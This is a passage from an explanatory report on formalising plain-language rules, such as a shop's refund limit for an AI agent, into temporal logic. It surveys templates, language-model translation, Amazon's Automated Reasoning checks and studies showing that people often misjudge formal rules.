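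FRET rules can be misread in a similar way. "When window_open the heating shall satisfy off" requires only that the heating be off at some point after the window opens, although it looks like the heating rule. This is because "when" refers to the moment the window opens, and FRET interprets a missing timing word as "eventually". Unlike Andrao and colleagues' participants, FRET always interprets "when" in the same way, but this helps only people who know that interpretation.

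### What templates leave out

Any list of templates leaves out some rules. AutoTap's menus can't express the rule that a red light must turn green or yellow next, although an expert can write it in LTL. None of its seven templates covers a rule about three events in a row, or one that applies to each of many refunds separately. VISPEC has templates for "always" and "at least once" but not for "until".

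People can often get around such limits by choosing better basic conditions. If the shop's system keeps a record of approvals, the refund rule doesn't need "until" at all. The owner can use AutoTap's most popular form, an event that depends on a state:

> A refund of more than $200 should only happen when the approvals log has a manager's entry for this order and this amount.

As a formula, this is G(large → approved), where "approved" refers to the particular refund. This is reading (a) from the earlier list, in which each large refund needs its own approval. The sentence avoids the operator that people misunderstand in two ways, and a program can check it by looking at one refund and one table.

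The complexity has moved into the condition, and whoever programs the lookup has to match the right order and the right amount. But programmers do that sort of work every day and can test it with ordinary examples, so the change is usually worthwhile.

People rarely seem to need more than the common forms. About 1% of the smart-home wishes and under 6% of the engineers' specifications fell outside them, though both figures probably understate the need, for the reasons above. But AutoTap's participants failed far more often than 1% of the time on tasks that the templates could express, so a longer list of templates would help them little. A long list also makes it harder to choose a template. While designing VISPEC, Hoxha and colleagues noticed that it became harder to use as they made it more expressive.

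### Whether a wrong choice is easier to notice

Templates rule out some errors completely. Every sentence in AutoTap contains "always", "never" or "only", so users cannot make the most common mistake in handwritten LTL, which is forgetting "always". They can still choose a sentence that means something other than what they intended.

A common wrong answer to the vacuum task was that "the curtain is open" and "the vacuum is on" should always occur together, which requires the combination that participants wanted to prevent. With that property, the vacuum starts whenever somebody opens the curtain. The error is obvious to a reader who knows the story, even one who knows no logic, but the people who chose this answer had read the story a minute earlier.

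The researchers themselves did not notice until after the study that one template was ambiguous. Its original wording, "[event] should always happen while [state]", could mean that the event must happen when the state begins, or that it may happen only during that state. They replaced "always" with "only".

A filled-in template can look right and still express the wrong rule. For the refund rule, suppose the owner picks the precedence pattern and fills it in as "a manager's approval comes before any refund of more than $200". Most people would agree to that sentence. But the pattern's formula is ¬large W approved, which is reading b, where one approval allows every later refund. A checklist of patterns would not reveal the mistake, because precedence is a sensible choice and the error comes from not specifying what the manager is approving.

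A wrong template is easier to notice than a wrong formula mainly because more people can look for the error. The owner could show the sentence about the curtain to almost anyone, whereas even researchers in the field missed the mistake in F(red ∧ X G ¬red). But neither the AutoTap nor the VISPEC study tested how often a second reader would catch a mistake, and people who write wrong rules seem to be poor at catching their own errors. It helps if the tool shows both the sentence and what the rule would do in a particular case. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) found that novices who judged example traces did as well on LTL as trained participants.

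For a small set of rules, someone who handles complaints can compare each completed template with the original wish and look for a case where they differ. If no template fits, it is better to record the wish as unformalised than to accept the closest template.

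## Translating plain language into logic with language models

An owner who uses a language model doesn't have to find a template that fits, because the model accepts any sentence. *NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) describes three generations of programs that translate English into temporal logic. Around 2009, researchers used software to sort sentences into a fixed list of patterns. Later they trained small models on pairs of sentences and formulas. More recent systems, such as the interactive tool nl2spec from 2023, mostly rely on large language models. Researchers now use nl2spec's sentences to test its successors.

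Models can usually get the syntax of a formula right. Getting the meaning right is harder, and passing simple logical checks is weak evidence that a model has done so. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) rewarded a model during training for formulas that at least one behaviour satisfies and at least one violates. About 86% of the model's formulas passed both checks, but only 28% meant the same as the reference formula, so more than half passed and still expressed a different rule. The model was small by current standards, so the 28% figure is a poor guide to what the best models can do.

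### How Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks work

Amazon Web Services sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. An airline could use it to stop a chatbot from promising refunds its policy doesn't allow. An, Bayless and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at Amazon, describe how the service works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) published the first version in November.

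The service formalises the policy once, in advance:

1. Software splits the document into passages.
2. A language model goes through each passage, picks out the statements that logic can express, and writes variables and rules for them. A variable might be "the visit is in the low season". If the model makes a syntax error, it gets the error message and tries again.
3. Software merges the results. It combines variables whose descriptions mean much the same, and renames variables that share a name but mean different things.
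4. People who know the policy can vet the rules. They can read them in a stilted English that a program produces from templates, write test questions, or have a solver generate test cases. This step is optional.

It then checks each answer the chatbot gives:

5. Three language models separately translate the question and answer into a premise (the facts of the case) and a conclusion.
6. A solver compares the translations. By default, the service gives a verdict only if all three agree.
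7. The solver compares the conclusion with the policy. The answer is "valid" if it follows from the policy and the premise, and "invalid" if they rule it out. If it could be true or false, the solver shows a case of each. If the premise itself contradicts the policy, the verdict is "impossible".

Step 4 can be a lot of work. The service produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules from a 274-page document. Its logic has no operators for time, so it can't express "until" directly, but it could express the refund rule as "a large refund requires an approval for this order and this amount".

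### The park-fee example

An and colleagues illustrate the service with a park's price list:

- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Seniors get 40% off, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half of their "final admission" with credits. Each credit is worth $1 and costs $0.60, and the park sells them in fives. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%.
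- A 10% tax applies to "the final expense".

A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and a chatbot tells her she can't. If she uses no credits, her fee is $37.50 less 40%, plus $10, or $32.50. Tax brings it to $35.75, so she is 35 cents short.

Using credits reduces her discount and raises her fee to $38.125, but she can pay $15 of it with credits that cost her only $9. She pays the other $23.125 in cash, so she spends $32.125. A 10% tax brings that to $35.3375, so she can afford to get in and has six cents left.

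The service therefore does not approve the chatbot's answer, and shows one case in which she gets in and one in which she doesn't. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 to judge the same answer, both models approved it. They had dismissed the credits because of the smaller discount, without working out the price. This shows an advantage of solvers, which don't skip a combination because it looks unpromising.

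However, the verdict depends on what "the final expense" means. The service treated it as the money the visitor spends, but it could equally mean the price of admission, however she pays for it. An and colleagues don't discuss the second reading, and the calculation here is this report's own. On that reading, the tax on a fee of $38.125 is $3.8125, so using credits costs her $35.9375 in total. Her cheapest option is then to use no credits and pay $35.75, which she can't afford, so the chatbot was right.

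"Final admission" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the fee before or after tax. The service limits credits to half of the fee before tax, which lets her use 15. If the limit is half of the fee including tax, she can use 20, and the verdict changes again.

| The tax applies to | The credit limit is half of | Cheapest total | Can she get in with $35.40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money she spends | The fee before tax | $35.34 | Yes |
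| The fee | The fee before tax | $35.75 | No |
| The fee | The fee including tax | $33.94 | Yes |

The service gave its translation a confidence score of 1.0, the maximum, because all three models translated the question and answer in the same way. But that score does not cover the policy. The service had already chosen one reading of the tax rule when it formalised the price list, and all three models worked from that version, so their agreement could not show whether the park meant something else. Someone at the park's ticket office could probably have cleared this up quickly.

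### What 99% soundness means

An and colleagues report that the service exceeds 99% soundness. They tested it on 563 answers to questions about written policies, 377 correct and 186 incorrect. They made most of the incorrect answers mechanically, by removing a necessary condition from a correct answer, reversing its claim, or merging conditions that contradict each other. The service judged each answer three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

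| | Correct answers | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 169 | 10 |
| Not approved | 962 | 548 |

Three different figures follow from these counts:

- Soundness, as the researchers define it, is the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals: 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%.
- Recall is the share of correct answers that the service approved: 169/1,131 = 14.9%.
- Of the 179 answers it approved, 10 were bad. That is 5.6%, or about one in 18.

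A customer who has just received an approved answer should care most about the last figure. The researchers chose the first because companies that run chatbots want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. They acknowledge that their measure rewards a system for withholding approval. A system that never approved anything would score 100%, and one that approved 3% of answers at random would score 99.0% on average.

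The researchers also had a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, read the policies and judge the answers directly. It approved 671 answers, of which 49 were bad, or about one in 14. The service's approvals were somewhat more reliable, but much of its advantage in soundness came from approving about a quarter as many answers. Comparing three translations instead of using only one reduced the service's wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but also reduced its correct approvals from 317 to 169. All these error rates are uncertain, since the ten wrong approvals could come from as few as four different answers.

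Low recall may be acceptable if staff handle the answers that the service doesn't approve. The chatbot can also use the solver's feedback to revise an answer. On real policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%, but the same checker gave both the feedback and the approval. In a similar experiment on the benchmark, the service approved 123 answers after up to ten rounds. A panel of language models judged the final answers and gave the service a soundness of 89.9%, which implies that the panel rejected about 50 of those 123. The panel also makes mistakes, but revising an answer until it passes makes it more likely that the approved answer contains an error the checker can't detect.

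The researchers used the formal policies in this benchmark exactly as the language model wrote them, and nobody checked whether they were faithful. A wrong rule could therefore lower the score, but only if a question depended on it. The researchers also note that their mechanical changes may not resemble the mistakes chatbots really make.

To see what vetting adds, they formalised an airline's refund policy with and without it, and ran the same 62 tests on both versions. The unvetted version approved 13 answers, two of them wrong, while the vetted version approved 20, all correct. Vetting took several hours of work, and the people who did it had already seen about two thirds of the tests, so some of the improvement may have come from fitting the vetted version to those tests.

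This policy starts with a broad rule that passengers get no refund if their flight operated and they didn't travel on it. Much later, it lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to board. The language model turned both passages into rules without exceptions, so the rules contradicted each other and the solver exposed the mistake. The policy also allows refunds after a delay of at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight qualify. Both readings are consistent, so a solver can't show which is right, and somebody who knows what the airline intends has to decide.

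### How well models translate clear sentences

Saha and colleagues' system, NeuroSTAR, translates into temporal logic and looks for concrete cases in which its translations differ. It starts from a sentence and a list of basic conditions:

1. Two language models, each at two levels of randomness, write four formulas.
2. Software finds traces that one formula allows and the others forbid, or the reverse.
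3. A panel of language-model judges reads these traces and votes on whether the sentence allows them.
4. The models revise their formulas in light of the votes, and the process repeats until the formulas agree closely enough.

This is similar to how three short traces distinguished the readings of the refund rule, except that language models, not the owner, answer the questions.

Before testing it, the researchers examined four standard sets of test sentences and removed 48.43% of the material. By their counts, the removed material included 76 exact copies of training examples, 60 ambiguous sentences, and 18 pairs whose formula was wrong, was trivial, or changed its meaning on finite traces. One of the ambiguous sentences told a robot to go first to one place, then go to another and stay there. The official answer allowed the robot to visit the second place before the first, so a translation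 that took "first" literally would have been marked wrong.

The ambiguous sentences all came from two of the four sets. Excluding them raised NeuroSTAR's accuracy from 87.8% to 96.4% on one set and from 75.8% to 100% on the other. An ordinary prompt with five examples did almost as well on the clear sentences, at 93.4% and 97.4%. The perfect score is limited evidence, since it covers only about 49 sentences built from eight fixed patterns. Still, the results suggest that current models make few mistakes on short, clear sentences when somebody has already supplied the right conditions.

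Real rules are harder to translate into logic. The researchers also tried NeuroSTAR on 108 sections of Virginia's driving law. These sections average 273 words, compared with 9 for the sentences in one of the standard sets. NeuroSTAR's four initial formulas all had the same meaning for only 25% of the sections, compared with 87% of the sentences in that set.

No official formulas exist for these laws, so the researchers took the shortest trace that broke each final formula and asked people whether it also broke the law. They said it did in 89 of 106 cases (84%). This test can reveal a formula that forbids something legal, but not one that allows something illegal.

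One of the researchers' own examples shows why that matters. Virginia drivers must pull over and stop when an ambulance approaches with its siren on, and stay there until it has passed. They must do so as quickly as traffic permits, which NeuroSTAR translated as "eventually". Simplified, its formula is:

G(ambulance approaching → F(stopped at the edge, and staying there until it has passed))

The researchers present this translation as an example of the system's strengths, and it handles the law's exceptions well. But "eventually" sets no deadline, so a car that ignores the ambulance and parks at the roadside an hour later satisfies the formula. By then the ambulance has passed and the car doesn't have to stay. The human check could not have caught this, since a car that never stops breaks both the formula and the law.

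The main limit Saha and colleagues found was missing vocabulary. NeuroSTAR could use only the 352 basic conditions that a language model had listed for the driving laws. The law on aggressive driving covers several kinds of behaviour, such as speeding and following too closely, but NeuroSTAR reduced it to "never drive aggressively" because "driving aggressively" was on the list. The formula isn't exactly wrong, but it hides everything the law requires inside one condition that somebody still has to define. Distances, speeds and named roads often disappeared in the same way. A model could also translate "do not harm my customers" as G ¬harmed, which would look successful but leave "harmed" undefined.

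### Translating there and back

Another way to check a formula without a reference answer is to translate it back into English. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) adds a second translation into logic. A language model turns a rule into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. Each step is a separate request, so the model sees only the text it is translating. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a model works out which step went wrong and repairs it, up to three times.

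They tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 150 Texas traffic rules and 77 Texas hunting, fishing and wildlife rules. At first, the two formulas matched for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the type of law. After repair, the formulas matched for 79% to 86% of the rules, and for up to 95% when Claude diagnosed the errors in GPT's translations.

This improvement doesn't mean the first formulas, the ones somebody would use, became better. When Claude handled the traffic rules, about three-quarters of its repairs changed only the back-translation or the second formula.

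The researchers also checked 25 of Claude's formulas by hand, without knowing which had passed. They judged 13 of the 14 that had passed to be faithful, and 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four were each wrong in one detail. So most of the failures were false alarms, and a difference this small between the two groups could easily be due to chance. In a larger automatic comparison of the English texts, serious changes of meaning were also more common among rules that failed, at 1.4 to 2.5 times the rate among rules that passed. Passing is therefore some evidence that a formula is faithful, but not strong evidence.

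Comparing formulas with a solver can catch mistakes that are missed when comparing the original English with the back-translation. Suppose a model omits "always" and writes "window open → heating off", which restricts only the first step. Another model may translate this back as "the heating is off whenever the window is open", because that is what people normally want. The back-translation then hides the mistake, a problem that *FormalRx* (2026) also points out. If a model turns that sentence into a second formula, it will probably include "always", and the solver will detect that the two formulas differ.

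Checking a formula by translating it back into English and comparing it with the original can miss many errors, as a study in mathematics shows. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) tested Herald, a system that translates maths problems into a formal language. An automatic judge compared each problem with a back-translation of Herald's formula. When Herald had one attempt at each test problem, the judge accepted 50% of its translations and human experts accepted 55%. When it had up to 128 attempts, the judge accepted 97.5% and the experts 63%.

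The extra attempts explain much of the gap. With enough tries, a translator will produce something the judge wrongly accepts. The same risk applies to any system that keeps repairing a formula until it passes a check, so the number of attempts is worth recording.

### Why translations can agree on the wrong meaning

Suppose each of three translators gets 10% of sentences wrong. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about only one sentence in a thousand, and even then they may disagree. But if the errors occur because one sentence in ten has an obvious reading that its author didn't intend, all three can be wrong about the same 10% of sentences, and adding a fourth translator would not help.

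In the refund example, a model translates "the agent must not refund more than $200 until a manager has approved" into ¬large W approved, which allows every later refund after one approval. It then translates the formula back into English as "the agent makes no refund above $200 before a manager has approved". Translating that sentence into logic gives ¬large W approved again. The solver confirms that the two formulas are equivalent, but no step checks which refund the manager approved.

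Omissions can go undetected in the same way. Amrollahi and colleagues warn that if the first formula leaves out part of a rule, the back-translation will too, and the two formulas will match. Translators can also make the same mistake because they have similar training or must use the same list of conditions. NeuroSTAR stops as soon as its four formulas are equivalent, even though they can all be wrong. Saha and colleagues accept this risk because the models in their tests agreed on a correct formula much more often than on a wrong one. However, those tests had reference answers, and there is none for a shop owner's rule.

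Disagreement between translations is therefore more useful than agreement. If two translations differ, a solver can produce a case where they give different results, and the owner can say what should happen. The owner still has to check what the translations mean even if they match.

### Mistakes by experts

Experts make mistakes even when they formalise precise statements, so ambiguity can't be the whole problem. Mathematicians have been translating theorems into Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and several groups have recently audited the translations.

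For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 papers from one of the field's top journals into formal statements. They wrote the statements by hand, and people with experience of Lean reviewed each one in depth. Two language models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, then checked the translations and found mistakes in 11 of the 50.

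In seven other cases, the translation was fine but the published theorem was false because it omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one. For example, one theorem limits a positive quantity to at most a multiple of log ℓ, which fails when ℓ is 1 because log 1 is 0. Specialists would exclude that case without thinking, but a formal statement includes it unless somebody rules it out.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) gives a better idea of where such errors come from. It describes a large collection of mathematical problems in Lean and classifies 291 translation errors that contributors have fixed. In 252 of them (87%), the original statement was accurate and explicit, but the translator got it wrong. In one case, a translator defined a polynomial with odd coefficients as one in which every coefficient is odd. Lean treats a polynomial as having infinitely many coefficients, which are all zero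 after the highest power. Zero is even, so no polynomial met the definition.

Older collections have similar problems. Ospanov and colleagues found mismatches between the English and formal versions of more than half of the 488 problems in miniF2F, a widely used test for AI provers. *ReForm* (2025) reports 16.4% for miniF2F and 38.5% for another collection, ProofNet. Ospanov and colleagues also count simplifications, such as a formal version that reveals the answer.

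Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on five collections, including different versions of the same collection, and proved 398 of the resulting warnings correct. Many of the other warnings concern Lean's conventions. For natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero gives zero. Conventions in business software can cause similar mistakes. For example, if a payment service records amounts in cents, "amount ≤ 200" limits refunds to two dollars.

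Unlike the shop owner, these translators knew the formal language and worked from texts far more precise than a rule about refunds. The *Formal Conjectures* team can also catch mistakes by regularly running an AI prover on its problems, since most of the proofs and disproofs the prover finds turn out to expose bad translations. People get suspicious when a famous open problem has a two-line proof, but nobody would be suspicious of an easy proof about a refund limit, and reading b is the easiest to prove.

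### Getting a better translation

A few precautions follow from these results:

1. Settle the ambiguities first. Models do much better on clear sentences, and no comparison of translations can recover a decision that nobody made.
2. Give the model a glossary, and ask it to list anything in the rule that it could not express with those terms. Otherwise it may hide the gap inside a vague condition.
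3. Get translations from different models, and show the owner any case in which they differ. Don't let the majority decide.
4. Ask a separate model to look for mistakes, especially at the edges: a refund of exactly $200, an order with no customer account, a day with no manager. Expect false alarms. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.2, it found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

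The owner still has to confirm the translation. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that includes this step when checking scripts for setting up computers. The system writes the request in a formal language that looks much like English, so that the user can confirm it before any proof begins.

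## Checking that the formal rule says what the person meant

Once a template or a language model has produced a formula, the owner has to decide whether it is the right one. Experiments suggest that reading the formula, or an English version of it, is a poor check, even for people who know the logic. People seem to do better when they judge revealing examples selected by software.

### Reading the rule

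Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested whether people can tell from a formal rule whether a robot will do what they want. The 62 participants, 49 of whom were unfamiliar with formal methods, were volunteers from the general public and formal methods research groups. The rules were in signal temporal logic (STL), a version of temporal logic for measured quantities and time limits.

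Each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60. Each case had a board for a simple game of capture the flag and a rule that restricted the blue team's moves. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeys the rule wins the game, some plan obeys the rule but can still lose, or no plan can obey the rule.

Suppose a rule requires the robot to bring the flag home within 30 steps and stay out of the top three rows. An opponent stands in the fourth row. One robot that follows the rule goes around the opponent and wins, but another also follows it and loses by walking straight into the opponent, so the rule is bad.

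On average, participants got 45% of the cases right, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three answers. But half of the 60 rules were good, so someone who approved every rule without reading it would have scored about 50%.

The participants also leaned towards approval. They were right more often than wrong about good rules, but the reverse was true for rules that let the blue team lose. They had to judge whether a robot following the rule would always win. Siu and colleagues suspect that people look for one winning plan and stop when they find it, which shows only that the robot can win.

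Participants were nearly as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong.

The format of the rules also made no significant difference to participants' accuracy. They saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees, and many preferred the text. The text translated the formulas symbol by symbol, so a well-written summary might do better. Still, the result is a reason for caution about any system in which users confirm a formula by reading a stilted English translation.

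Siu and colleagues found signs of the same bias when they reanalysed data from *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), in which Greenman and colleagues asked people to judge traces. Those participants knew some temporal logic and judged only one trace at a time, and they did better overall. But they had more trouble recognising a trace that broke a formula than one that satisfied it.

The game differs from a real check. Participants were new to the task, had not chosen the rules, and lost only a small bonus if they were wrong, whereas a shop owner knows the shop and has money at stake. But the participants also had a much simpler goal to check against, winning a game whose rules they had just learned. An owner may have to compare the formula with a goal that is still partly undecided.

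Researchers have mostly assumed that people can understand formal rules. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this kind of claim about temporal logic, and none had tested it on anyone but their own authors.

### Making readers work through examples

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether having to explore a rule first helps people judge it. They studied 55 people, again mostly from the general public. The game was similar but had only two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The rules used words such as "always" and "eventually" instead of symbols.

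A control group only judged the rules, while two other groups first had to draw paths for the robot. They had to draw three paths that obeyed a rule and won to approve it, or one path that obeyed it and lost to reject it. In one of the two drawing groups, software also checked whether each path obeyed the rule.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the rules only | 62% | 20 minutes |
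| Drew paths, without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. After the researchers excluded eight people who had given up, each group had only 13 to 15 members, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. But people who did the extra work took roughly twice as long and were still wrong about a third of the time.

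Without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the rule they were supposed to follow. When a rule was bad, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn paths that followed it than people who rightly rejected it. This makes sense because a bad rule can allow many winning paths as well as a losing one, so three winning paths are easy to find and are weak evidence that the rule is right.

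One participant had a better method: imagine that the robot is trying to get caught, and see whether the rule would stop it. The shop owner could likewise imagine an agent trying to give away as much money as possible. The formula ¬large W approved would allow that agent to wait for one approval and then empty the account.

Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could show such edge cases automatically. They also wonder whether lawyers and compliance officers might be better than logicians at finding them, because they are used to looking for cases that meet a requirement but defeat its purpose. The experiment tested neither idea, but the second is encouraging for the bank compliance officer who knows the regulations but no formal logic.

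### Older evidence from Z

Researchers had noticed similar problems in the 1990s with Z, a language that describes software using sets and logic. In *Evaluating formal specifications*, Vinter (1998) asked whether people make the same mistakes in Z that psychologists had found in ordinary-language reasoning. According to Siu and colleagues' summary, computer scientists trained in Z often relied on everyday habits of thought. For example, they treated a case as relevant because it shared terms with a rule, whether or not the rule applied to it. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

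People also reasoned less logically when a specification described familiar things. This matters for the refund rule, which mentions managers, approvals and customers. A reader who knows how shops work will assume that an approval covers one refund, even if the formula doesn't include that limit.

Students taking a course on specification did better. They interpreted Z's symbols correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79% of the time, and incomplete operations 63% of the time. But they were in the middle of learning the language, and their scores fell when questions required more than recognising a symbol. *Measuring human inferential complexity in formal specifications* proposes a tentative model for predicting which parts of a Z specification will mislead readers, so that the specification's writers can change them.

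### Letting software choose the examples

Hurley and colleagues' participants had to invent their own examples, and people tend to think of the cases they already expect. Software can instead look for cases that reveal a mistake. TiCoder, which Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, does this for ordinary programs:

1. A language model writes several candidate programs for the user's request, along with several tests. A test is an input and a proposed output.
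2. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
3. It scores each test by how evenly the test divides the candidates. If p programs pass and f fail, the score is the smaller of p and f divided by the larger. An even split scores 1, and a test on which all the programs agree scores 0.
4. It shows the user the test with the highest score and asks whether the output is right. The user can also answer that the input makes no sense.
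5. It discards every program that contradicts the user's answer, and repeats the process.

A question that splits the candidates evenly is best because either answer removes half of them. If every question does this, three are enough to narrow eight candidates to one.

The same method works for formal rules, with traces instead of tests. The refund sentence had four readings: (a) each large refund needs its own approval; (b) one approval unlocks all later large refunds; (c) the same as (b), except that an approval must eventually come; or (d) the limit applies to a customer's total until the first approval. The table gives the scores of three possible questions under TiCoder's formula.

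| What happens | a | b | c | d | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gives one customer $150 on Monday and $150 on Tuesday, and no manager ever approves anything | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | 1 |
| The agent only answers questions, with no refunds and no approvals | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | 1/3 |
| A manager approves one refund, and the agent then gives $250 to each of two customers | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | 1/3 |

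An owner who worries about fraud objects to the two payments of $150, which eliminates a and b. The same owner sees nothing wrong with a quiet day, which eliminates c. These two answers leave only d of the four candidates, and a program that stopped here would send it to the prover.

But d is wrong too. It also lets one approval cover every refund, which the owner would have objected to in the last row of the table. The owner wants a fifth rule that no candidate expressed, in which every refund that takes a customer's total above $200 needs its own approval. By this point, TiCoder's formula gives the last question a score of 0 because only one candidate is left.

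Choosing between candidate rules is an efficient way to find the best one, but it can't show that the best one says what the owner meant. To check that, the software has to keep asking the owner questions after only one candidate is left. The most useful questions are about things that the remaining rule allows but the owner might not want.

### How well people judged TiCoder's examples

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder on 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from academia. (Lahiri, one of TiCoder's developers, describes them all as professional developers, which is a slight overstatement.) In each task, participants were given five programs written for the same request and had to find the correct one or decide that there was none. Everybody did three tasks, each with a different version of the assistant.

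| What the assistant asked participants to do | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Read all five programs | 40% |
| Say whether two tests were right, then read the remaining programs | 84% |
| Supply the correct output for two tests, then read the remaining programs | 64% |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, but the rise to 64% is not. Participants reported less mental effort with both versions of TiCoder and did not take longer.

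Some of this improvement came from having less to read, because participants who judged the tests correctly had only three or four programs left. The researchers had also picked tests they knew would eliminate at least one wrong program, and in real use a language model might not produce a test that useful. The study therefore shows that people can judge well-chosen tests correctly, and that their answers help.

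Participants found it easier to judge an output than to supply one, as one task shows. The program had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the output 0 accepted it, but half of the participants who had to supply the output wrote 3.

Fakhoury and colleagues ask whether people would have noticed the mistake if the test had shown the output 3. In another task, both tests had wrong outputs and everyone who judged them rejected them, so participants were not simply approving whatever they saw. But a proposed answer may still mislead people when it is the same wrong answer they would have given themselves.

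A mistaken answer is costly, because TiCoder then discards every correct program. The researchers therefore want users to be able to skip a question.

In a larger test, the researchers replaced the user with a reference program that always gave the right answer. With GPT-4-32k, a model from 2023, the assistant's top suggestion solved 67% of short programming problems before any questions, 82% after one question, and 84% after five. Real users will do less well because they make mistakes.

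A test of this kind is easier to judge than a long trace of an agent's actions, so these results may not fully carry over to traces. The best evidence on traces is the study by Prasad, Austen and colleagues, in which novices who judged traces did as well on LTL as people with training. Examples also seem to help experts. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that generates examples from a formula so that the person who wrote it can revise it if the examples aren't what they had in mind. The researchers, who have backgrounds in logic, used it to correct their own formulas.

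### Too strict or too loose

A rule can reject correct behaviour or accept incorrect behaviour, and finding each error takes a different kind of example. Lahiri calls a specification **sound** if it avoids the first error and **complete** if it avoids the second, so a faithful rule is both. (An and colleagues used "soundness" in a different sense.)

Lahiri's example is a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. GPT-4 wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. It has two conditions:

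- Every element of the result is in both lists.
- The result contains no duplicates.

Expert reviewers labelled this specification "strong", but an empty list satisfies it whatever the two lists contain. A prover would therefore verify a useless program that always returned an empty list. To rule this out, the first condition must require that an element is in the result if and only if it is in both lists.

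Software can find such mistakes with a few examples whose answers are known. For example, the common elements of the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] are [2, 3]. The software tests soundness by checking that the specification accepts this result. It tests completeness by changing the result in various ways and counting how many of the wrong versions the specification rejects.

| Result | Is it right? | Original specification | Corrected specification |
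|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2, 3, 5 | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2, 2, 3 | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2 | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| Empty list | No | Accepts | Rejects |

On these examples, both specifications are sound. The original rejects two of the four wrong results, so its completeness is 50%, while the corrected version's is 100%. The software can check this using only the specification and the examples, without a finished program.

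Lahiri's *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024) applied this method to about 150 Dafny specifications, most of them written by GPT-4. The results agreed closely with human labels, though Lahiri reports that the human labellers gave three wrong labels and missed two inconsistent specifications.

The scores depend heavily on the examples. A specification can pass ten tests and still reject correct behaviour that nobody tried. The wrong versions are useful only if they resemble mistakes that people might make.

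For the refund rule, an owner could write down five refunds the agent should pay and five it should refuse. Reading c is unsound, since it forbids a quiet day with no approvals. Reading b is incomplete, because it allows $250 refunds that no manager has looked at. A list of only ordinary refunds the agent should pay would never reveal the problem with b, so the owner has to include refunds it should refuse. The owner should also write the list before seeing the formula or its English version, because a plausible rule may influence what they think is right.

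### Summaries computed from the rule

An example covers only one case, but people need to know everything a rule allows before they approve it. Siu and colleagues' participants could not work this out by reading, but software can sometimes compute it.

*Exploring Large Language Models for Access Control Policy Synthesis and Summarization* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents PolicySummarizer, a tool for access policies in Amazon's cloud. These policies control who may do what with which files. Each statement in a policy either allows or denies access, and a request succeeds only if at least one statement allows it and none denies it.

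For example, a musician might want to publish some songs and lyrics but keep other files private. The first version of the policy allows everyone to read every file, and then denies everyone access to every file. Because a denial overrides a permission, nobody can read anything. In the second version, the denial covers every file except those that match a pattern for songs or a pattern for lyrics. This version is correct, but a reader has to work out how the permission, the denial and the exception combine.

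PolicySummarizer does it in four steps:

1. It translates the policy into a logical formula whose solutions are the requests that the policy allows.
2. From the formula, it computes an exact pattern for the names of all the files people can reach. This pattern is often too long for anyone to read.
3. It draws sample names from the exact pattern, typically about 1,000, and asks a language model for a short pattern that covers them.
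4. It measures the overlap between the short pattern and the exact one, which is the number of names that match both divided by the number that match either. If the overlap is high enough, it shows the short pattern. Otherwise it shows the exact one.

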